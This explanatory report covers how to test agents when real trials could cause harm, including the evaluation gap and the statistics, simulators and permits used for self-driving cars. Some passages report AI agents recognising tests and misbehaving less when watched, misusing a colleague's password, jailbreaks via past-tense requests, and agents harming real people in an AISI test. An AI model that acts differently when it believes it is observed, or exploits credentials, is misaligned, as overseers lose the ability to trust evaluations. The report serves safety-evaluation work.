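# Evaluating Dangerous Behaviour of Agents When Real-World Trials Could Cause Harm

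## Testing when the real trial is too dangerous

Safety testing aims to find out, before an autonomous machine or program operates among people, whether it will harm them. Often the most direct experiment cannot be run. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a robot that carries linen along its corridors will stop when a patient stumbles into its path. The surest test would be to have patients do this repeatedly with the robot at full speed, and count the injuries. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of over 500 works on robots and other AI systems that act physically, lists this difficulty first among its open problems. Ethics and the law rule out systematic trials in which a robot may hurt someone, so researchers cannot run the experiments from which they would learn the most about the gravest risks.

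The hospital could instead simulate a corridor and a patient on a computer, build a mock corridor in a warehouse, push a padded dummy in front of the robot, or let the robot work one quiet ward at night with a porter walking beside it. The conditions in each test differ from those of an ordinary day with real patients, and the evidence is more useful the more closely they match. Programs that act through a computer pose the same difficulty, because the surest way to learn whether an AI system would misuse a company's passwords is to give it the passwords and risk the misuse.

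### Agents, capability and propensity

The linen robot and the AI system with the passwords are both agents, meaning systems that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little or no step-by-step human direction. A self-driving car is a narrow agent because it only drives. A general agent runs on a general-purpose AI model and can take on many kinds of task with many kinds of tool. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, describe the usual design as a language model inside a scaffold, which is ordinary software that feeds the model emails, files or images and turns its output into a command, a message or a movement.

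The scaffold matters for testing. If a tester asks a bare model whether it would copy itself to escape replacement, the model can only answer in text. An agent would learn of its replacement from one email among lunch plans and fire-safety documents, and it would have the means to act on it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the bare model's answer is poor evidence of what the agent would do.

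Dangerous behaviour is an action, or a failure to act, that can injure people or damage their property. A car that turns across a cyclist's path behaves dangerously, and so does a coding agent that wipes a company's live database to clear an error message. The danger depends on both the act and its surroundings. For example, a robot arm can swing at full speed in a locked cage without hurting anyone. Most substitutes for the real trial therefore keep the act but remove whatever it could harm.

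An agent has a capability if it would usually succeed at something when it tried. Its propensities are what it tends to do when it is free to choose. A coding agent that can write a working program to break into a server has that capability. If it also breaks into servers whenever this makes a task easier, it has the propensity too. Engineers of simpler machines seldom need the distinction, because a braking controller that can stop the car in a given situation will stop it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that with general agents the likelihood of harm depends on both capability and propensity, and that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

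Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* why it is so hard to rule anything out. A model that passes a test has the capability, but one that fails may still have it, since the tester may not have found the way to bring it out. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of a common type in one benchmark. With a different scaffold, it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them over several attempts. Tests of propensity have the same limitation. An agent that takes an apparent chance to misbehave undetected has shown that it will misbehave in at least some situations, but one that doesn't may still misbehave elsewhere, or may have noticed the trap.

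### Four substitutes

In a simulation, a computer generates the world the agent acts on, so the agent's actions have no effect outside it. For example, a driving program might steer a simulated car through simulated traffic. A simulation differs from the real world wherever its makers left something out or got it wrong. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in physical AI systems, lists assumptions common in simulators: calibrated sensors, bounded noise, fixed delays, motors that follow commands exactly, simplified contact between objects, and episodes that can be reset.

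A staged environment is a real place or network that testers build for a test, intending to control everything the agent can reach. Examples include a test track with dummy pedestrians and a cyber range, which is a closed network where agents or people can practise break-ins. The physics or software is real, but the environment lacks members of the public and anything the testers didn't think to include.

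A proxy is a harmless stand-in whose result testers take as evidence about the harmful case, as when a surgical robot operates on a pig organ before it operates on a patient. The test leaves out the harmful case itself, so someone has to show separately that the stand-in resembles it in the respects that matter. For software agents, *PropensityBench* (2025) provides harmless tools that imitate dangerous capabilities, puts the agents under pressure to finish a task, and records whether they use those tools. Because the tools supply the skill, the result reflects the agent's choice rather than its ability.

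Gradual exposure means putting a system into real use on a small scale under close supervision, then expanding its use as evidence of safety builds up. For example, a trial might start with a few self-driving cars on a few streets, each with a human ready to take the wheel. Gradual exposure offers less protection than the other substitutes because real people bear the remaining risk. It is also slow, because rare failures seldom appear while exposure is small.

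Regulators tend to ask for several substitutes at once. According to UN News (2026), the UN regulation on automated driving requires manufacturers to use simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) argue in *AI Sandboxes* for testing in sequence because each stage drops an assumption that the previous one relied on and brings a new risk. Connecting real hardware to a simulated world reveals the true delays but can cause real damage, while a supervised field trial reveals real operating conditions but could injure people. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes that testers move to the next stage only when they have evidence that the safety claim still holds with the added realism and exposure, and that they add physical failures to the simulation as new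 scenarios.

### Three gaps between test and use

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how an AI system behaves in tests before release and how it behaves in the world.

Let s stand for a situation that the agent may meet, P_use(s) for the share of its real work that s makes up, and h_use(s) for the chance that it takes a harmful action there. The real rate of harm is the sum over all situations:

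R_use = Σ P_use(s) × h_use(s)

A test yields a sum of the same form, with the test's own mix of situations and the agent's behaviour under test:

R_test = Σ P_test(s) × h_test(s)

The tester has R_test and wants R_use. One more quantity helps to separate the reasons why they differ. Let h_blind(s) be the chance of a harmful action in the test's version of s if the agent treated that version exactly as it treats real use. Nobody can observe h_blind directly. But adding and subtracting Σ P_test(s) × h_use(s) and Σ P_test(s) × h_blind(s) splits R_use − R_test, with nothing left over, into three parts:

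- Coverage: Σ [P_use(s) − P_test(s)] × h_use(s)
- Sim-to-real gap: Σ P_test(s) × [h_use(s) − h_blind(s)]
- Evaluation awareness: Σ P_test(s) × [h_blind(s) − h_test(s)]

Coverage concerns which situations the test contains, and in what proportion. A car company can count how often roads are wet, but the list of situations a general agent might face is open-ended. Bengio and colleagues mention that researchers got around models' safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense, a variation the training had evidently not prepared the models for. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that anyone can write down a probability distribution over a language model's inputs, but that doing so gives no reason to think future users will follow it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that when agents deal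 with other organisations' agents in an open market, the range of counterparties is unlimited and keeps changing, so test results become outdated. An agent's own choices also affect P_use, since a resourceful agent can get itself into situations that nobody listed.

A sim-to-real gap arises when a test includes the relevant situation but reproduces it inaccurately. Physical tests can have this gap too, for example if a mock corridor has the wrong floor. *RT-Safe* (2026) isolates one such inaccuracy. Many tests of AI-controlled robots freeze the world while the model works out its next action, whereas real pedestrians keep walking. The benchmark had eight models that handle both images and text control agents in a simulated city, once with the world frozen during each decision and once in real time. The agents completed about as many tasks either way (91.3% frozen, 94.1% in real time), but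 collisions rose 12.3-fold in real time. Both versions were simulations, so this figure doesn't predict what would happen on an actual street. It does show that freezing the world can hide a large increase in collisions, which the usual task-completion score doesn't reveal. Simulators learned from data have another problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a simulator is of little use for evaluating a system unless it is sufficiently independent of that system. If both learned from the same data, they may make the same errors.

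Evaluation awareness is an agent's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. Its part of the sum is zero if the agent has the same policy, or way of choosing actions, in test and in use. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) identifies this as an implicit assumption of current safety practice. Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, described in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), provide direct evidence against it. Suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation led to more covert misbehaviour, and introducing reasoning about being in a test led to less. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared real traffic with traditional alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend, and found signs of evaluation awareness roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in the tests.

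But suspicion alone does not spoil a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that if the task itself makes a model suspicious, the same task will make it suspicious in real use, so the test still represents that use reasonably well. The test becomes less representative when the suspicion comes from cues that only the test environment contains. The resulting error can also make the agent look worse than it is, because an agent that wrongly takes its surroundings for a simulation might do things that it would not do to people it believed to be real.

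An invented example shows how the three parts combine. A general agent looks after a company's servers. Most of its work is routine, but sometimes it lacks permission for a task and has access to a colleague's password. During occasional outages, its instruments give misleading readings. The testers have anticipated the password situation but not the outages.

| Situation | P_use | P_test | h_use | h_blind | h_test |
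|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Password within reach | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Outage | 0.01 | 0 | 0.30 | not in test | not in test |

The test finds 8 harmful actions per 10,000 tasks, but the real rate is 57. The sim-to-real gap accounts for 4 of the 49 that the test misses, because the test servers answer faster than the real ones, which halves the errors in routine work. Incomplete coverage accounts for another 9. Evaluation awareness accounts for the remaining 36, because the agent recognises the password as bait nine times out of ten.

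Coverage matters here. The outage alone causes 30 of the 57 harmful actions, though it makes up only one task in a hundred. The coverage figure is small only because the testers also over-represented the password situation, which partly cancels the error of leaving out the outage. If they correct the proportions of the two situations they know about, their estimate falls from 8 to about 6, further from the truth. If they also stop the agent from recognising the test and slow the test servers to a realistic speed, the estimate rises to 27, and no further improvement to those two situations will bring it closer to 57.

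More trials give a more precise estimate of R_test, the failure rate in the test, but they don't make the test more representative of real use. By the rule of three, n independent trials without a failure put R_test below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats a large enough sample as one of several requirements. The test's inputs must also represent those of real use, and good results must reflect a general property of the system rather than just an ability to pass the test.

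### Prediction and containment

Predictive validity is how well a test predicts real behaviour. Containment refers to the barriers that stop the test from harming or otherwise affecting anything outside it. A test can do well on one and badly on the other. A simulation on a computer with no network connection may predict badly despite being well contained, while a trial on public roads may predict well with hardly any containment. Singh and colleagues therefore assess the two separately and treat a claim about real use as no stronger than the weakest kind of evidence it needs, so even perfect containment cannot make up for a poor model of the world.

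Realism and safety conflict in practice because the connections that make a test realistic can also allow it to cause harm. Singh and colleagues describe what happens when testers replace a simulated machine with a real one. The software is the same, but a late command that would have spoiled some data in the simulation can now reach a powered motor.

Computer security has a well-developed way to contain a program, the sandbox, which checks the program's requests for files, memory and connections and restricts what it can reach. This works as long as the program cannot reach anything without making a request. A robot arm is harder to contain because, once its motors have power, its weight and speed can injure someone without passing any permission check. Testers cannot undo an injury the way they can reset a simulation. They can still limit the harm with cages, speed limits and emergency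 stops, provided that these work independently of the system being tested. Singh and colleagues warn that a stop command provides no independent barrier if it waits in the same blocked queue as every other command. Complete containment would also defeat the purpose of many tests. For example, if a cage keeps everyone away from a linen robot, testers cannot see how the robot responds to a stumbling patient.

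An agent with internet access poses the same problem even without a body. It can reach other people and their computers, and nobody can take back a message once someone has acted on it. Testers could substitute a recorded copy of the internet, but the people in it could not reply to the agent. They could filter the traffic, but the filter would have to recognise harm in advance, and a note to a software maintainer may be a courtesy or a fraud depending on what it says and whether it is true. Testers can have good reasons to leave the connection open, since agents need to download tools and a human attacker would be online too. AISI left it open for such reasons in a July 2026 test, and according to its *Incident Report*, the agents acted against real people and organisations. Singh and colleagues note that even when a plant is simulated, a single live credential on the host computer or a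 forgotten link to other software can let an agent's actions affect systems outside the simulation.

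## Self-driving cars in simulation

Developers of self-driving cars do most of their test driving in simulation. They could in principle establish a car's safety by letting it drive in ordinary traffic and comparing its death rate with that of human drivers. However, American drivers have a fatal accident only about once in 90 million miles, so the comparison would take a very long time and put other road users at risk throughout. How far simulation can replace real miles depends on how many real miles this comparison would need.

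### The mileage problem

Suppose that a car has the same small chance p of a fatal crash in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. Its chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is then (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n clean miles wants the highest value of p that is still believable, and by convention rejects any value that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The limit is where

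(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3, which gives the rule of three, p ≈ 3/n.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to cars in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*. There were 32,719 deaths on American roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Putting p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ into the formula gives n ≈ 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a single death during that time would increase the number of miles required.

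Even a clean record of that length shows only that the car is probably no worse than a human driver. Measuring its death rate to within 20% takes far more driving, because the margin of error on a count of x deaths is about 1.96/√x of the count. Testers would have to wait for (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles if the car is as safe as a human driver. Showing that a car is safer than human drivers by 20% takes about 5 billion miles, and even then a car that is 20% safer has only a 50% chance of passing. Raising that chance (the "power" of the test) to 80% takes 11 billion miles. For a car that is only 5% safer, the same 80% chance takes 215 billion miles.

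Kalra and Paddock give the same calculations for injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths. The times in brackets are for the 100-car fleet.

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, given a clean record | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
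| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| 20% better than human drivers, with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

A company can learn a good deal about everyday crashes from real-world driving, but less about deaths. Estimating the death rate from the everyday crash rate would be risky, because an automated car could have fewer minor collisions than human drivers do and still have a rare fault that kills people.

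*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists similar estimates from Mobileye (30 billion miles) and Volvo (5 billion), for different sizes of improvement, and objects that all of them rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters little for a 20% improvement, where the calculation expects dozens of deaths, but a lot for very safe cars. For a car that is 90% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula with 80% power gives about 70 million miles, which must be too low because even a car with a perfect record needs 275 million miles to show that it is no worse than human drivers. The objection doesn't apply to the 275 million figure, which is calculated without the normal distribution.

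The calculations also assume that the car does not change during testing. In the journal version of the study, *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock add that developers will probably improve the software as tests reveal its faults, and that proving the changed car safe may then take more miles of testing.

Engineers had run into this problem long before self-driving cars. Airliners are commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Finding and fixing bugs doesn't make the method practical,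 because the bugs that remain rarely appear. For one program they analysed, a simple model of debugging implied that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program was reliable enough, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. Under their model, an observer who begins with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to see a billion hours without failure, unless they had good reason to trust the program from the start.

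### What prior evidence can save

Developers usually have some reason to trust a car before it reaches the road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier beliefs with new data, to work out how many miles of road testing such reasons can replace. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify that much detail. Zhao and colleagues ask mainly for one number, the assessor's confidence that the car meets its engineering goal, and assume the worst about everything else.

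Say the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, with a fatality rate of ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, and the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets it. In the worst case, a car that misses the goal is only just more dangerous than a human driver, because a slightly bad car is the hardest to expose. The odds in favour of the good car start at 9 to 1. Clean miles improve them, since a bad car would have been likelier to kill someone, and after n miles they have grown by a factor of about e^(n(p − ε)), where p is the human rate. The assessor wants 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1:

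9 × e^(n(p − ε)) = 19

The solution is n ≈ 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million miles, more than the RAND figure. Deaths during the test sharply increase the required mileage, even for the confident assessor. After 43 deaths, this method requires 79 billion miles to support the claim that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, compared with 5 billion by the RAND calculation.

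The same mathematics can be used to work out how many more miles are needed after a software update. Suppose one version has driven 69 million clean miles and the company then updates it. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million more, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is well over twice what the first version needed because the assessor had strong prior confidence in the old version but has only the weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse. A company that updates its cars every few weeks could hardly drive 170 million miles each time.

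The saving depends on where the initial 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation, and separate verification of simple backup systems that can bring the car to a safe stop. Littlewood and Strigini insist that strong prior beliefs must have a scientific foundation. An assessor who overstates the 90% will accept too few miles. In effect, the Bayesian method relies on simulation for much of the evidence that would otherwise come from road testing.

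### Replays, libraries and adversaries

Simulation can cover long distances quickly. If 10,000 computers each simulated a car driving at 25 miles per hour in real time, they would cover 275 million miles in about 46 days. According to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had driven over 20 million autonomous miles by 2020 and simulated more than 10 billion. But the 11 billion miles needed to show a 20% improvement would take the same 10,000 computers five years, for a single version of the software. Most simulated miles are also as uneventful as real ones, so testers try to focus their computing time on the moments when something could go wrong.

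The simplest method is to replay a recorded drive and see what new software would have done. The other road users did what the recording shows, so the situation can certainly happen. But they don't react when the new software acts differently from the old. If it brakes earlier, the recorded car behind may pass straight through it. Testers can replace recorded road users with simulated ones that respond, but then the result depends on a model of how people drive. Recordings also contain few crashes. nuScenes, a public dataset that researchers often use, has 1,000 urban scenes of 20 seconds each, or about five and a half hours of driving.

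A scenario library is a collection of hazardous situations, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping out, with varied speeds, distances and timing. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) describes tests of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, on families of scenarios built from reconstructed crashes in a Chinese accident database. An algorithm that concentrated on variations likely to be dangerous covered 84% of the safety-critical scenarios, substantially more than random testing did. The 84% applies only to variations on the chosen types of crash.

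In a 2021 study, Waymo researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, where the company's cars were operating, and simulated its car in place of the vehicles involved. In 52 simulations, the car replaced the vehicle that had started the chain of events, and none of the crashes happened. In 39, it replaced a vehicle that had to respond. It avoided 32 of those crashes and made four less severe. In the remaining three, another vehicle struck it from behind.

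This is good evidence that the software would avoid many of the mistakes that kill people, such as speeding and running red lights, but weaker evidence about the car's overall death rate. Even if the 52 cases were a random sample of such crashes, the failure rate could still be as high as about 6% by the rule of three. The larger limitation is that the list contains only crashes that human drivers had, so it couldn't include mistakes that only an automated car would make, such as misreading an odd reflection as open road. The company also ran the study itself, with its own simulator.

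Every scenario library has gaps, which testers fill by assumption. If a car copes with a lorry pulling out 20 metres ahead, they assume it would also cope at 30 metres. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, checked whether such assumptions hold for driving software. One property they looked for was that a car which passes a hard test also passes easier versions of it. Another was that a car which can complete a manoeuvre from one position can also complete it from the positions it passes through on the way. Most of the eight openly available autopilots they tested did not satisfy these properties. If commercial systems resemble them, which the study doesn't establish, then testing a few distances is much weaker evidence about the whole range than it seems.

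Testers can have an algorithm search for test scenarios instead of choosing them in advance. In adversarial search, a program controls one or more other road users and tries to cause a collision. *Dynasto* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. Its adversary is a single car on a simulated two-lane highway, and the adversary's score increases when the car under test crashes.

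The easiest way for an adversary to cause a crash is to do something no driver could avoid, like swerving into the next car at full speed. Li and colleagues found that many existing methods generate such tests and so fail cars unfairly. *Dynasto* includes a validity check in the adversary's score, using safe distances that depend on the situation and on how hard the cars can brake. This rewards the adversary for exposing plausible failures that are relevant to safety.

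Realism is harder to define. In *Evaluation as Evolution*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) start from a model that has learned ordinary traffic from recordings. They push the model towards collisions but penalise it for straying from how people normally drive. The method found 9% more collisions than the best rival methods on one public dataset and up to 21% more on another. They then trained the driving software on the failures, which made it more robust. This is a sensible use of a test, but those scenarios can no longer serve as independent evidence, so an assessor would want a fresh set.

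Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, compared generated crashes with real ones and found that the drivers produced by two earlier generators behaved unrealistically. People in real crashes typically brake harder as the collision approaches, but the generated drivers mostly kept accelerating and hardly reacted. A car could therefore do better or worse against these drivers than it would against real ones.

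### Turning crashes into a crash rate

Adversarial search finds crashes but doesn't show how often they would happen in real traffic. A hundred simulated collisions could represent one real collision in a million miles or one in a billion. Importance sampling estimates that rate. The tester simulates dangerous encounters more often than they occur in real traffic, records how much more often, and corrects for the difference afterwards.

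Let x stand for one simulated encounter, P(x) for its probability in natural traffic and q(x) for its probability in the altered simulation. Each crash then counts with the weight

w(x) = P(x) / q(x)

and the estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of all crashes divided by the number of runs. An encounter that the tester has made 10,000 times more common counts for one ten-thousandth of a crash. The average comes out the same as in natural traffic, so statisticians call the estimate unbiased.

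Making crashes more common in simulation can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the car crashes in one natural encounter in a million and the tester wants a typical relative error of 10%. For a rare event, this error is about one divided by the square root of the number of events seen, so the tester needs about 100 crashes. Plain sampling would take 100 × 1,000,000 = 10⁸ runs. If the altered simulation makes the car crash in 1% of runs, 100 crashes take only 10⁴ runs. Each crash gets a weight of 10⁻⁶/10⁻² = 10⁻⁴, so the estimate is 100 × 10⁻⁴ / 10⁴ = 10⁻⁶, which matches the natural crash rate and takes one ten-thousandth as many runs.

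The correction is only as accurate as P(x). If drivers in the traffic model run red lights a tenth as often as real drivers do, the weights of those crashes are ten times too small. More runs won't fix this error, and nothing in the results will look wrong.

The method also fails if the altered simulation never produces some kinds of crash. Suppose that half of the one-in-a-million crashes are of a kind that the tester's algorithm doesn't classify as dangerous. The 10,000 runs will contain about 100 crashes of the other kind and almost certainly none of this one. The estimate will be half the true rate, but the calculated error will still be about 10%.

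*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a common cause of this failure. Testers often use a stand-in for a particular car to build a library of scenarios that are dangerous for it, but the stand-in may fail in different situations from the real system. The paper's method updates its predictions as it gets results from the real system. When there is enough data, it also draws a fixed share of the runs from natural traffic, so that every kind of failure eventually turns up.

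The safeguard makes the estimate correct on average, but it can take a very large number of runs to reveal the crashes that the algorithm overlooks. If that share is one run in ten, a kind of crash that the algorithm overlooks appears one-tenth as often as it would under plain sampling. The unrecognised crashes in the example happen in one natural encounter in two million, so they would appear about once in 20 million runs, and a test of 10,000 runs would almost certainly miss them.

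### Dense reinforcement learning and its successors

Raising the probability of one event is easy, but a traffic scene is harder to handle because many vehicles make decisions repeatedly. If a simulator alters all of those decisions, each run's weight is the product of hundreds of small corrections. The weights then vary so much that a few runs dominate the average, and the gain from altering the decisions disappears.

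*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes a practical way to test self-driving cars in simulation. The background vehicles drive naturally nearly all the time, following patterns from recorded traffic. At critical moments, a neural network raises the chance that one of them makes a dangerous move, and the simulator records the change so that it can correct the weight given to the result.

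The network had to learn when to interfere, and ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this because almost every moment of driving is harmless. Feng and colleagues removed the harmless stretches from the training data and joined up what remained, which is what "dense" refers to. They kept moments such as another driver running a red light, an example given by Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles.

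The method estimated crash rates between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than sampling simulated traffic without interfering with it, but this speed-up does not make the traffic model more accurate. The team also ran the method with a physical car running the open-source software Autoware on highway and urban test tracks, where the surrounding traffic was virtual.

Later work has focused on that model and on how an examiner might use it. *TeraSim* (2025) uses data from real safety-critical events to set how often various hazards occur, so that the simulation has a realistic overall accident rate. It retains the acceleration of 1,000 to 100,000 times. Matching the overall rate is a useful check, but a simulator with too many rear-end collisions and too few at junctions could still match it. Peng and colleagues therefore compare the mix of crash types as well, and their generator's mix was closer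 to the real one than those of rival methods. They used the generator to build more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, which showed differences between five driving programs more clearly than ordinary recorded scenes did.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes a two-part test, which a successor, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), develops further. One part tests whether the car can handle each of a set of specified situations. The other estimates the car's crash rate by driving it through simulated natural traffic with importance sampling. The two parts partly make up for each other's weaknesses, since a car with a low average crash rate could still fail badly in one uncommon situation, and a list of passed scenarios doesn't provide an average crash rate.

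### Checking the simulator

A crash rate from any of these methods applies only to the simulator. The UN's test method for automated driving sets out how an assessor should judge whether a simulator is credible enough to meet the UN regulation. The assessor checks what the simulator can and can't represent, how closely its output matches real measurements, whether its code and data are sound, whether its users are competent, and whether it suits the operating domain. Medical simulation has a comparable standard.

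The most direct way to check a simulator is to drive a manoeuvre on a track, reproduce it in the simulator, and compare what the sensors detected, how the car moved, or whether it stopped in time. Real runs vary even when engineers try to repeat them exactly, so a fair comparison requires many real runs.

A simulator that closely matches real driving on average can still have an important error. If the simulated car stops half a metre shorter than the real one, most runs are unaffected because there are many metres to spare. But whenever the simulated car stops less than half a metre from a pedestrian, the real car would have hit them, and rare crashes often depend on such small margins. Engineers can safely check the simulator against gentle manoeuvres on a real track, but they need it most for violent ones. Peng and colleagues partly fill this gap by comparing generated crashes with records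 of real ones, but this checks how realistic the simulated human drivers are, not how the automated car would behave in the same crash.

Mixed-reality testing exposes a real vehicle to simulated hazards. *The ultimate driving test for AI* (Urtasun, 2025) describes how Waabi, a company that develops self-driving trucks, does this. A real truck drives on a closed track while an onboard simulator alters its camera and laser scanner readings within a few milliseconds. The driving software then receives signals showing a child running out from behind a parked car, or a drunk driver approaching head-on. The real truck has to brake or steer, but the simulated traffic puts no one in danger.

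The brakes, tyres and road surface are all real, so mixed reality removes one large source of the sim-to-real gap. The child's movement and appearance to the sensors are still simulated. If the simulator draws pedestrians more clearly than a real camera would see them at dusk, the truck will stop more reliably in the test than it would on the road. Urtasun heads the company, and her article gives no figures for how closely these runs match runs with physical obstacles. Engineers could measure the match for harmless cases by putting a real dummy and a simulated one in the same place and comparing the truck's responses.

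Waabi's simulator, like a growing number of others, relies on machine learning. In earlier simulators, artists and programmers built each street and wrote rules for each driver. A learned world model derives streets and driver behaviour from recordings and generates new scenes similar to those recorded. It is therefore more likely to capture details that no programmer would have thought to include, such as how drivers edge forward at a junction.

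A learned simulator is likely to be least reliable where it has the least data, and that includes crashes. Peng and colleagues concluded that there were too few usable crash records to train a general crash generator, so their system instead retrieves a similar real crash and uses it to steer a model trained on ordinary driving. Wang and colleagues warn that a learned simulator may also not provide an independent test if it learned from the same recordings as the software it tests. If those recordings contain no wheelchair on a motorway, the simulator is unlikely to produce one and the software may not recognise one.

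Some developers use a digital twin, a simulator continuously updated with data from the roads and vehicles it represents. This helps when roadworks appear or traffic changes. In *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation*, Liu (2026) proposes a digital twin for finding risky scenarios, but accepts that its usefulness still depends on how faithful the model is and how well its results transfer to real driving.

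### Surprises that the simulator lacks

A common objection to testing in simulation is that a simulator contains only the situations its makers thought of, so a car might pass a billion simulated miles and then meet one that nobody had modelled. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about mathematical proofs of software, which apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings and can't rule out that the description is wrong.

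Defenders of simulation can reply that its makers only have to supply the parts of a situation, because the interactions of many simulated road users combine them. For example, a cyclist might move out around a stopped bus just as an oncoming driver turns across the lane. The bus, the cyclist and the driver are each doing something ordinary, and a simulator that runs long enough will combine these actions even if no one imagined the result. *TeraSim* aims to uncover unknown dangers by generating traffic in this way, and adversarial search speeds the process up.

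The reply works for new combinations of familiar parts, but not for parts the simulator lacks. If the simulator has no floodwater, or no police officers waving traffic through a red light, searching will not produce them. Only real driving can show how often things missing from the simulator lead to a death, and the rule of three applies here too. Ten million real miles without such a death would still be consistent with up to 30 per 100 million miles, about 28 times the death rate of human drivers.

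Milder surprises are more frequent, so testers can learn from them sooner. If a car stops in front of a flooded underpass because its software cannot interpret the scene, developers learn that they need to add floodwater to the simulator, and they can then test thousands of variations. This improves the next version of the software, but it depends on the first encounter being mild.

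## Self-driving cars on public roads

Developers limit the danger of driving in real traffic by increasing exposure gradually. A company developing robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver, usually begins on a closed track. It then drives on public streets with a safety driver, an employee at the wheel who takes over when the software makes a mistake. Later it removes the safety driver, but only within a small operating domain, such as a few districts in dry weather. If that goes well, it adds more streets, higher speeds and worse weather.

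Testers lose some control at each step. As Li and colleagues point out, they still decide what the other cars do on a closed track, but on a public road they choose only the route. According to Future Transport News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service*, Nuro, an American developer partway through this process, began road tests with safety drivers in December 2025 for a planned service in the San Francisco Bay Area. Selected employees of its partner Uber began taking trips the following April.

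### California's permits

California hosts much of this testing. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles there in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them without a driver, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used to set no minimum mileage between one permit and the next. Its new rules, announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), require a company to test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to deploy its vehicles commercially. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* also requires more testing when a company wants to change the conditions of an existing deployment permit.

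| Stage | Test miles, ordinary cars | Test miles, heavy vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| With a safety driver | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Driverless, before deployment | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Before a change to a deployment permit | 25,000 more | 250,000 more |

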